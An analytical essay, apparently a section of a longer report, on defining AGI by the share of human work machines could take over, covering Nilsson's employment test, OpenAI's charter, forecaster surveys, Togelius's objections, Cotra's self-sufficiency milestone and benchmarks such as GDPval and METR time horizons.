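In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a similar measure, the "employment test", to replace the Turing test. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes it at length. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the "fraction of these jobs" that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson took the jobs for his test from America's Job Bank, an official listing, and printed a sample of 22, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, geographer and marriage counsellor. The full list has more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson (2008) in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*.

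He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered that human-level AI could hardly mean anything less, since people already do every one of them. No single person does them all, however. MIRI's article on AGI suggests turning the test into a series of vocational exams, such as the written and driving tests for a lorry licence, and concedes that probably no one person could pass them all. It argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly any of the exams given a lifetime to train for each, and that a general machine would train much faster.

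Nilsson's fraction gives every job equal weight. A machine that could replace geographers and proofreaders would score 2 out of 22 on the printed sample, the same as one that could replace retail salespeople and home health aides, who are far more numerous. The weights in the formula for *T* correct this.

Nilsson also changed what his test required. In his first version, programs had to perform people's jobs. He later wrote, as quoted by MIRI, that "we can finesse the matter" of whether anyone has actually automated a job, and test instead whether we could automate it. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

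### The charter as a version of the formula

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Each phrase corresponds to some part of the formula, although the charter doesn't specify the tasks, their weights, the comparison group or the judge. "Economically valuable work" is the list of tasks, and suggests weighting them by pay. "Most" puts the threshold just above one half. "Highly autonomous" is the condition that the machine works without human help, though the charter applies it to the whole system rather than to each task. This distinction matters in the town, where the system answers customers alone but needs a supervisor for the books.

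"Outperform humans" sets the required quality of work. If it refers to quality alone, a machine exactly as good as every worker, at a hundredth of the price, would score zero. The charter presumably wasn't meant to exclude such a machine, but including it requires a rule about cost, which the charter lacks. The charter also lacks a base date, so the list of valuable work may change while the machines are improving.

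In *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2026 comparison of definitions, Todd interprets the charter as requiring that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for "almost any job". This test is clearer because an employer's preference combines quality, cost and the trouble of supervision. It is also much harder to meet than the charter's "most", since "almost any" suggests a threshold of perhaps 95%. On his reading, the AI of early 2026 plainly fell short.

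Anyone claiming that a system meets the charter's definition therefore needs evidence of how much labour it can replace. Aguilera Briones found that without such evidence, the economic definitions cannot be used to decide whether a system is AGI. OpenAI has not since made the wording more precise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but omits the charter's explanation of what AGI is.

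### Full substitution

Some funders of research on AI risk have set the threshold at or near 100%. The Future Fund, which offered prizes for essays on the future of AI, asked entrants to imagine AI that is "fully substitutable for human labor". In that scenario, for any person who can do any job, a computer program could do the same job for $25 an hour or less. AI could do all the work of entire companies, including management.

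A fixed price is easy to check but treats occupations unequally. At $25 an hour, a program that did a surgeon's work would be a bargain, but one that did the work of a dishwasher earning $15 an hour would qualify and still find no buyer. Open Philanthropy's rules for a similar contest avoided this by asking for "roughly human cost or less". They required AI that people could "quickly and affordably" train for nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks. A system not yet trained to do tax work would therefore qualify for it if people could train it cheaply in a week, whereas under the Future Fund's wording somebody would have to train it first.

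In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) drops the cost limit and defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. In his model, each kind of work *ω* takes *α*(*ω*) units of computing power to replicate, and AGI exists once that number is finite, however large, for all of them. He includes physical work, assuming that computers can control whatever machinery it needs, and work that seems to depend on a human touch. He argues that an artificial therapist that knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was always available might make up for not being human, even if it was too expensive to use.

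That last argument is doubtful for work whose value depends partly on who does it. For example, more computing power can improve therapeutic advice, but it cannot make a machine the patient's own priest. Several of the surveys discussed below address this with an instruction to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

### Tasks and occupations

If every occupation consisted of ten equally long tasks, a machine that could do nine of the ten in each occupation could do 90% of the work but could not take over a single job.

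Estimates of how much work could be automated in real economies also depend heavily on the unit of analysis. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk. A 2016 OECD study arrived at 9%. Sendfull's *Principle #2* attributes the difference to Frey and Osborne treating each job as indivisible, while the OECD treated it as a collection of tasks.

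In this case, counting by occupation gave the higher figure, because an occupation that looked automatable overall counted in full, including the parts that were hard to automate. In the example of the ten occupations, it gives the lower figure, because a single task the machine can't do disqualifies the whole job. Anyone who counts by occupation therefore has to say how much of a job a machine must be able to do. Counting by task avoids that decision, but the list of tasks has to include the work that connects the others, such as noticing that a form is missing or deciding what to do next. Otherwise, a machine can score 100% and still be unable to do anybody's job.

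### Feasibility and adoption

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* describes AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human levels "and thus automate them". Automation does not follow directly from the ability to perform a task. Feasibility means a system could do the work at an acceptable quality and cost, while adoption means people use it for that work.

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models the two separately. (Song's paper also relies on a theory of value in which only human labour creates new value, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.) The technical ceiling *q* is the share of tasks that machines could do, and *α* is the share they actually do. Adoption grows at the rate

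d*α*/d*t* = *λ* × (*q* − *α*) × *G*,

where *λ* is the speed at which firms adjust and *G* is a gate between 0 and 1 that opens as machines become cheaper than workers. If *w* is the wage and *m* the cost of the machine, *G* = 1/(1 + e^(−*κ*(*w* − *m*)/*w*)), and a larger *κ* makes firms more sensitive to the difference.

Suppose machines could do 90% of tasks but do only 20%, with *λ* at 0.2 per year and *κ* at 5. If a machine costs the same as a worker, the gate is half open and adoption grows by 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 7 percentage points a year. If it costs twice as much, adoption grows by about a tenth of a point a year, and if it costs a tenth as much, by about 14 points. Even if machines could suddenly do everything at almost no cost, adoption with the same *λ* would take about three and a half years to rise from zero to 50%, and about 23 years to reach 99%. These numbers are only illustrations,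 and the model assumes that the technical ceiling will eventually approach 100%. But they show that AGI could arrive decades later under a definition based on use than under one based on ability, even with the same machines.

The transferable share *T* measures feasibility, but more strictly than Song's ceiling does, because it leaves out tasks that cost too much. Adoption will usually be lower than *T*, but it can be higher if companies give work to machines that don't meet the stated quality. For example, a company may replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that does the job badly.

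Even if machines can do all work, people may still do some of it in the long run. In Restrepo's model, computing power is always limited, so society uses it where it is worth most. Suppose an hour of hotel reception takes computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere, and a person will do it for $30. The person keeps the job, although a machine could do it. Restrepo expects machines to enter all "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, such as producing energy or food. People may keep some of the rest, such as crafts and hospitality, but their wages can never exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

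Rising adoption also doesn't necessarily mean less work for people. In Song's model, human work shrinks only if *α* grows fast enough to outweigh growth in total work. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and their share rises by one percentage point a year. In the first year, the human share falls from 50% to 49%, a 2% drop. If total work grows by 3% that year, people still end up with slightly more to do. A count of jobs lost would therefore be a poor substitute for *T*.

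### One system or many, desk work or all work

The Future Fund added that the program for each job was "not necessarily the same one every time". Under that rule, a thousand specialised programs that each did a thousandth of all human work would together count as AGI, even though each was narrow. MIRI's article describes a less extreme case, a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs of its day, and says it would not be generally intelligent because it might be unable to transfer what it learned in one field to another.

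A thousand programs that can together replace the workforce might be useless for a job invented next year, whereas a single system that can learn jobs could learn the new one. This difference matters for defining AGI, even if it hardly matters to someone worried about wages. Nilsson himself wanted systems that people could teach to do any job, rather than a special program for each. Andrew Ng's test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* checks for this ability more directly. A judge might train the machine as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while continuing to give it feedback, and the machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person. If the labour criterion is to test for generality, it has to apply to one system at a time, because applied to all machines together it measures the state of technology.

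The result also depends on whether the definition counts only desk work or all work. In the town, desk work takes up 450 of the 1,000 hours. Under the looser cost limit, the system can do 300 hours of work, which is 67% of the desk work but only 30% of all work. With a threshold of one half, the system qualifies as AGI only if the definition is limited to desk work.

### What forecasters were asked

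Surveys show how much these distinctions matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The survey asked when various milestones would become feasible, and it worded the main question in two ways for different groups. One group of 1,714 forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

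The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. If occupations consist of tasks, these dates are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The gap between the two dates exceeded sixty years in all three editions of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023).

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the group asked about occupations had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often in computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.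 The 2024 version also suggests that some people may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The version published in a journal in 2025 omits both suggestions. Nobody has shown which explanation is right, but the wording clearly had a large effect, since the respondents came from the same pool and the difference was 69 years.

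The answers can also change quickly. A year earlier, the 2022 edition had given 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. In the six years before that, the date for every task had moved by one year.

A 2019 survey used a definition closer to the labour criterion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that under this definition, machines must "collectively" perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do that task in 2019. The definition sets a threshold, a comparison group and a base date, and it allows the tasks to be divided among many systems. However, it sets no cost limit and gives every task equal weight.

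The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most complete definition in any of these surveys. A single commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely most panellists were to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year this would happen if it did.

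| Survey and question | Work covered | Whom machines must beat | Cost limit | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | every task | human workers | below the worker's | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | every occupation | human workers | below the worker's | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | five times the worker's | 2050, if before 2100 |
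| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | the same | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The median superforecaster and the median expert both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. For the experts, half of that 80% falls after 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

The dates 2047 and 2050 are close, but they don't show agreement because the questions had little in common. The institute left out physical work and allowed a much higher price, which should make its milestone easier to reach. On the other hand, it required a single system and compared it with professionals near the top of their field. It also asked when a panel would agree, and panellists may be slow to agree even after the system exists. A footnote to the institute's article describes the milestone differently,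 as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster who used that description would have reason to give a later date.

### The case for the criterion

Under the labour criterion, a machine has to match the people who were paid to do each task at the base date. Comparing the machine with a workforce avoids having to imagine a well-educated adult who is good at everything, or to conclude that a deaf person falls short of general intelligence. The drawback is that the standard is very high. A machine that could take over half of all human work would have a far wider range than any person who ever lived, but it still wouldn't count as AGI if the threshold were 90%.

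*T* also has a natural unit, unlike an average of different test scores. An increase of 0.1 in *T* always represents a tenth of the hours, or of the wages, at the base date. The last tenth may be much harder to automate than the first, so a system with a *T* of 0.5 isn't necessarily halfway to AGI in any other sense.

The criterion also concerns something people outside the field want to know. Todd argues that a machine with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything would be more like an addition to the labour force and could lead to explosive growth or to people losing control. Smaller values of *T* are also informative because, according to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, automation can have dramatic effects on wages and output well before it reaches every task.

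Finally, the criterion doesn't depend on general intelligence existing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, because scientists now study many separate capabilities instead. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* largely accepts this but replies that AGI can still make sense as a kind of product. Everyone knows what a word processor is, even though nobody has a scientific theory of word processing in general. Word processors took over a great deal of work that offices in the 1960s paid typists to do, though people still earn a living by writing. AGI would likewise be a machine that people use instead of hiring someone, but for a much wider range of tasks.

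This reply assumes that many intellectual tasks come "bundled together", so that a single product can cover them. If each kind of work needed its own product, companies would sell thousands of labour-transfer technologies and none would deserve the name AGI. The comparison also leaves open how much work is enough. People recognised the word processor without agreeing on what percentage of a secretary's job it had to do, but applying the labour criterion requires someone to choose such a percentage.

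## Whether the labour criterion survives its objections

A percentage of human work means little unless we specify which work, and the work people do keeps changing. Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a book about AGI, makes this his main objection to OpenAI's charter in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024). Once a machine outperforms people at a valuable task, the task becomes cheap, and people leave it for other work. Someone living a thousand years ago would hardly have believed that few of their descendants would farm and many would be management consultants or rheumatologists. Togelius finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at work they invented in response to that technology.

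### A village that stops farming

Suppose a village does 100 hours of work, 60 of them farming. Machines take over 55 of the farming hours, and the people who worked those hours move to other work. Competition then lowers the price of the machines' output to that of only 5 hours of human work.

| Hours, or their worth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People farming | 60 | 5 |
| People doing other work | 40 | 95 |
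| Output of the machines | 0 | 5 |

A fixed basket keeps the original 100 hours, so 55% of all work has passed to the machines. An updated basket counts what the village produces afterwards, and the machines account for 5 of 105 hours' worth of that output, a little under 5%.

The fixed basket correctly shows how much of the old work people no longer have to do. But 55% is "most" work, so using this basket with the charter's threshold would imply that farm machinery outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The basket also leaves out the 55 hours of new work, none of which the machines can do.

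The updated basket has a stranger fault, because it measures price as much as ability. If the machines were less efficient and their food sold for 40 hours of work instead of 5, they would account for 40 of 140 hours' worth, or 29%, which is about six times the score of the more efficient machines. For the same reason, a system that did all of today's desk work for almost nothing might account for a tiny share of the economy's value. A high share is more informative than a low one. In Restrepo's model, where machines can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. But that evidence would come long after AGI arrived.

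Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, constructs the best economic definition of AGI he can before rejecting it. Under this definition, a system is AGI if it can do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding those that require handling physical objects. It must need minimal instruction and be competitive with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. Togelius sees two ways to handle changes in which tasks are valuable, and he objects to both. If the definition covers only the tasks that are valuable in January 2025, AGI "will mean something else next year". If it also covers tasks that become valuable later, nobody could tell whether a system qualified without waiting decades.

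The first problem is smaller than it sounds. Statistical offices periodically revise the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, and the measure remains meaningful. Suppose 2% of working hours move to new tasks each year. A system that could do 95% of the work in the 2025 basket could do at least 93% of the work in the 2026 basket, even if it could do none of the new tasks. After 20 years that minimum would fall to 55%, so the basket's date matters, but a verdict would rarely change from one year to the next.

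As for the second objection, nobody can test a system on all future work, which some definitions of AGI include. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, for example, defines AGI as a technology that can substitute for people in all labour tasks, including any that arise later. But examiners could test a system on some future work by keeping a copy unchanged for a year or two, then giving it tasks that didn't exist when its developers finished it. Togelius's history shows that past machines, such as tractors, couldn't take up the new jobs that people moved into. Whether a system that learns jobs could do so is an open question, and calling the idea "preposterous" assumes that it couldn't.

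Togelius's objection therefore defeats a criterion with no date and one based on the machines' share of economic value, but not one that uses a dated basket of work followed by a test on newer work. The result would still be relative to a period. Togelius is right that a language model taken back to the distant past would have been of limited use, since it could give advice but could not milk the cows, but someone who asks about work in 2025 can accept that.

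### Looms, tractors and spreadsheets

Looms took over weaving, tractors took over ploughing, and spreadsheets took over much of the arithmetic that clerks did by hand. None of these machines is general, yet together they and their successors have replaced a large part of the work people did in 1800. If transferred work were the only criterion, that collection of machines would count as AGI.

Requiring a machine to work without human help excludes many machines, since a tractor needs a driver and a spreadsheet needs someone to fill it in. But a driverless tractor would meet this requirement and be no more general than an ordinary one. Requiring a single system to do a wide range of work excludes the driverless tractor too, although a developer could get around that rule by packaging specialised programs together. Suppose a basket has 1,000 equally weighted tasks, and a company sells 900 programs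 as a single product, each written for a different task. That product can do 90% of the work.

The obvious repair is to require the system to learn its tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Examiners can check this by adding 50 tasks unknown to its developers. The box of programs would probably fail all 50, while a system that can learn jobs might pass 45.

The repair needs a rule about what counts as rebuilding. Togelius would allow "a simple prompt or a single example", which is less than most new employees get. A fairer rule would give the system whatever a qualified new employee would receive, such as manuals, access to the files and a few weeks of corrections. The system could keep notes and learn from its mistakes, but its developers could not write new code or retrain it for that job. It could also operate any tool or robot already on the market, just as a driver who changes lorries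 is still the same driver. Under these rules, narrow machines are no longer counterexamples.

The rule about a single system could matter a great deal in practice. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects companies to prefer cheap, specialised robots that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person nearby to carry parts or make repairs. If he is right, machines could take over nearly all physical work without any of them being general.

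Another difficulty is that the surrounding tasks can affect whether a machine should do a given task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that a firm may do best to give a machine a step that a person does more cheaply in isolation, because the machine handles the neighbouring steps well. For example, suppose a person takes 4 minutes to do a step and a machine takes 5, including failed attempts. If the machine also does the steps before and after, passing the work to a person and back might add 6 minutes of explaining and checking, so the machine should do the step. In an office where the machine usually fails at those other steps, the person should do it.

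The same task could therefore count as transferable in one firm and not in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up results from tasks tested separately. Examiners can reduce it by testing the system on whole jobs, or at least on long stretches of them.

### Capable systems that nobody uses

A system could also be general without taking over any work. The law might reserve a job for people, customers might distrust the machine, or there might be too few chips to run it. Measuring whether a system could do the work, rather than whether it does, deals with most of these cases, but examiners still have to separate inability from other obstacles.

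*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) divides each task in an American database of occupations into subtasks and asks three questions about each subtask: whether a person does it more effectively, whether a law or institution requires a person, and whether it loses its value if AI does it. Only a yes to the first question is evidence that the machine lacks an ability. If a system drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, a law against using its drafts should not lower its score.

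When hardware is scarce, examiners should apply a different rule and test whether a copy of the system can do each job, rather than whether enough copies exist to do every job at once. For example, there might be enough chips to replace any one accountant but not all accountants at once.

Aguilera Briones objects that feasibility is hard to settle without deployment, and recent experience supports this objection. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, built with the help of hundreds of professionals. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Slow adoption could explain some of that gap, but Epoch AI also blames the benchmark.

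About six years before his conversation with Cotra, Lee saw small delivery robots that seemed to work well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere, possibly because of repairs, maintenance and low profit margins. Lee also says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix. He points out that workers in chip factories know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. A list of tasks compiled by outsiders would probably miss this knowledge.

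These examples show that a demonstration is not enough, but economy-wide deployment isn't necessary either. Drug regulators judge whether a medicine works from trials on a sample of patients. Similarly, examiners could place a system in a random sample of real jobs, chosen in proportion to the hours people spend on them, and have judges compare its work with a person's without knowing which is which. Four hundred placements would estimate a success rate near 90% to within about three percentage points. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and some employers would refuse to take part, which could bias the sample. The objection defeats claims based on benchmarks alone, but the criterion survives it as long as the test includes some deployment.

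### Work that people want a person to do

Some work loses its point when a machine does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give athletes as an example, because the appeal of sport depends on human struggle and achievement. Chess is an even clearer case, because top players still have jobs although engines are much cheaper and play much better, as noted in an exchange about *AGI will not make labor worthless*.

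One way to identify such work is to ask whether buyers would object on learning that a machine had done it, even if the result was identical. Most people would not mind if a machine had prepared their tax return, but spectators at a chess match would want a refund if machines had played it. Some therapy patients would object and others would not.

Leaving this work out of the basket is reasonable, since not being human isn't a lack of ability. But examiners could use the exclusion to excuse any failure. If they exclude 10% of working hours and a system can do 90% of the rest, it can do only 81% of the total. Examiners should therefore decide what to exclude before the test and report its share of the total hours.

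Thompson and colleagues suggest an alternative definition, in which AGI exists when machines can do some set of tasks, not necessarily all, that is sufficient for the economy to grow without limit. This avoids the problem of athletes but creates a worse one, because in the model economy they use to motivate the definition, unlimited growth in any single task is enough. A machine that could do only that task would therefore count as AGI. Examiners also could not apply the definition, since nobody could observe growth without limit, though the condition is useful in a theory of growth.

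Unpaid work raises the opposite problem, because it is often useful but has no wage. Suppose the people of a town do 1,000 hours of paid work and 800 hours of unpaid cooking, cleaning and care. A system that can do 900 of the paid hours and none of the unpaid ones can do 90% of the paid work but only half of all the work. Togelius says one limit of the economic definition is that it neglects things nobody has "figured out how to monetize".

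The objection is right that unpaid work has no wages to weight it by, but it can be weighted by hours, which time-use surveys record. A machine that cleans a kitchen does the same work whether or not the owner would have paid a cleaner. Some unpaid activities, such as playing with one's own children, belong with sport and chess because people don't want to hand them over to machines. A criterion limited to paid work can still be useful for studying employment, provided its name includes the word "paid".

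### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage explains why the hotel receptionist in the example based on Restrepo's model kept a job that a machine could do. It depends on what a worker or machine gives up by doing one thing instead of another, and it can keep people employed even if machines are better at every job.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* explains this with an example about doctors. An AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Suppose she could produce only $50 as an engineer.

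| Who does what | AI produces | Person produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the doctor, person is the engineer | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI is the engineer, person is the doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good as the human at medicine and forty times as good at engineering. Together they produce more than twice as much when the human works as the doctor and the AI as the engineer than when the roles are reversed. Swapping their jobs would add $800 of medical value but lose $1,950 of engineering value. The human doctor therefore keeps her job as long as computing power is scarce.

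People can keep jobs that machines are able to do, so comparative advantage is no objection to a criterion based on feasibility. But it does reveal a flaw in the usual rule that the machine must be cheaper than the human. Engineering firms in the example would pay up to $2,000 for the computing power that a medical appointment requires. If that became the market price, the AI doctor would cost far more than the human one, and the system would fail the test in medicine because it was so good at engineering.

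Examiners can avoid this by counting the cost of producing the computing power, including chips, buildings and electricity, rather than the price that competing users would pay for it. They should also publish results for several cost limits, because a single limit would hide the difference between a system that cannot do a task and one that can do it but costs too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

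Employment would also be a poor measure of AGI because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Noahpinion's argument depends on a constraint that affects AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. If AI and people compete for the same scarce resource, the argument may not hold. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but the city land and labour needed to keep them had become more valuable in other uses. Noahpinion thinks people could similarly lose out to AI in competition for energy, though he expects governments to step in.

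Barnett argues that fixed resources such as land could eventually push wages below what a person needs to survive, and puts the chance of this within 20 years at about one in three. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. But Restrepo assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and concedes that the argument fails if other resources limit production. Both economists assume machines that can do all human work. Whether wages then rise or collapse depends on what else is scarce, so we couldn't use either outcome to tell whether AGI had arrived.

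### Economic value and cognition

A more basic objection is that economic value isn't a property of a mind. Aguilera Briones notes that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and works at scale, without matching human cognition. A system could also match human cognition in areas where nobody pays for the work. Displacement can also be misleading because some of the work may go to other people rather than to a machine. Self-service tills, for example, reduced the need for cashiers partly because customers now scan their own shopping.

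Defenders of the criterion can reply that they measure consequences on purpose, because consequences are what most people outside the field care about. Aguilera Briones accepts that this approach may suit a forecast about labour, but not a direct measurement of cognition.

That seems right, and the criterion's supporters should concede it. A high score would not show that a system understands its work, has experiences or learns as efficiently as a child. It would still be evidence of broad ability, because the repaired test includes unfamiliar jobs and requires a system to do the work itself. That last requirement would exclude the till, which needs a customer to scan the shopping.

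### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a milestone that requires no judgement about what work is worth. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems, including the chips, power stations, factories and robots it depends on, that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that "every human being suddenly dropped dead". The machines would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and eventually invent new technology as resources ran short.

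ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports a similar definition from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He defines AGI as an AI that could independently continue civilisation in robotic bodies if all humans disappeared. He admits that this is "a very difficult definition to measure".

Cotra's milestone avoids several problems with the labour criterion. It needs no weights, wages or comparison group, and the list of tasks can change freely, because the milestone depends on whether the machines keep going. A preference for watching human athletes doesn't affect it either. Two people can disagree about the date and still mean the same thing by the milestone. In January 2026 Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee later gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree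 mostly about robots, repairs and practical knowledge.

However, nobody can run the decisive test. Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI population still needs, which she guesses is in the tens of millions today. Lee doubts that this number could soon fall to a few thousand, because people do small but necessary jobs in so many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. To estimate the number, someone would have to map the whole supply chain and judge which tasks machines could do. The labour criterion requires much the same evidence, but for a different list of tasks.

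Smaller tests are possible, and in a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers what would happen to one sector if its human workers disappeared. Farming would stop, even though modern machines have increased harvests enormously. She calls a sector's machines "adequate" once they can produce anything at all by themselves. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. A company could test adequacy by keeping everyone out of a mine for a month. But Cotra expects the first adequate systems to go unnoticed, because nobody would hand a whole sector to machines that could barely run it.

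Cotra's milestone also depends on deployment. If companies still employed people to run power stations, the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient, even if a system could do the work. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain quickly once they can. It also suits her research on whether AI could take over the world, because machines that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

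Cotra's milestone is less suitable than the labour criterion as a definition of AGI. A system could do nearly all human work in trials and still depend on people because nobody had built enough robots. A self-sufficient population of machines would need great skill at mining, engineering and research, but it might be very bad at teaching children or settling a dispute between neighbours. The labour criterion is easier to measure in advance and covers more of what people do. Cotra's milestone is better for judging when machines could do without people.

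### The criterion after the repairs

In its most defensible form, the labour criterion would call a system AGI, relative to the work of a stated year, if it met all of these conditions:

- **Work:** It can do at least 90% of the work people did that year, weighted by hours and including unpaid work. Examiners exclude beforehand any work that people specifically want a person to do, and publish its share of the total.
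- **Standard:** It does each job at least as well as the median person who did that job in the stated year, without human help beyond what such a person would receive.
- **Cost:** Producing the computing power and equipment it uses costs no more than the human labour it would replace. Examiners also publish results for higher limits.
- **Generality:** It is a single system, which its developers fix before the test. It learns each job from what a qualified new employee would get.
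- **Evidence:** Independent examiners test it in a random sample of real jobs, with legal permission where necessary, and publish the margin of error.
- **New work:** It also succeeds at 90% of a sample of tasks that arose after its developers fixed it.

The 90% figure and the weighting of work by hours are both choices. Someone interested only in office work could apply the same conditions to it, as long as they called the result "desk-work AGI". The stated year should be recent, because a system that could do 90% of the work of 1800 might be able to do little besides farm work.

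These conditions rule out the tractor, the box of 900 programs and a chatbot that does well only in examinations. A capable system could still meet them if the law kept it out of work, or if its human competitors all still had jobs. Under the last condition, no developer could show on launch day that its new model was AGI, because the work for the final test would not exist yet.

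## How much work AI systems can take over now

Nobody has yet fully tested the labour criterion on a random sample of real jobs. Researchers have instead measured parts of the problem, from single desk tasks to employment in a whole industry. The same system can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

### Single tasks

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, from their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

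According to Gizmodo, other professionals from the same field then compare the model's work with the task writer's, without knowing which is which, and rate it as better, as good or worse. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December, and the best model later reached about 74%.

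If two equally good professionals did every task and the graders called 10% of the comparisons a tie, each would win or tie 55% of the time. A rate of 70.9% is well above that parity level. But it doesn't mean that a company could hand over 70.9% of the tasks, because the rate doesn't measure how bad the other 29% were. A report that loses because of a clumsy layout counts the same as one that loses because of an invented figure.

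GDPval is strict in comparing models with very experienced people rather than with the median worker, but it is lenient in other respects. Patwardhan and colleagues refer to "real-world economically valuable tasks" in one version of the abstract, but narrow this in another to digital knowledge work, which leaves out nursing, cooking and building. Models also did better when the instructions gave them more context, which workers in most jobs have to find out for themselves. Every occupation counts equally, as in Nilsson's employment test.

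In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improves gradually on many tasks rather than in sudden jumps on a few. If that continues, AI should become able to take over a little more work in many occupations at once, rather than whole occupations one after another. However, the sample includes only tasks that a language model could attempt, so it cannot show how much work lies outside that group.

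### The length of a task

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the probability of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that probability is 50%.

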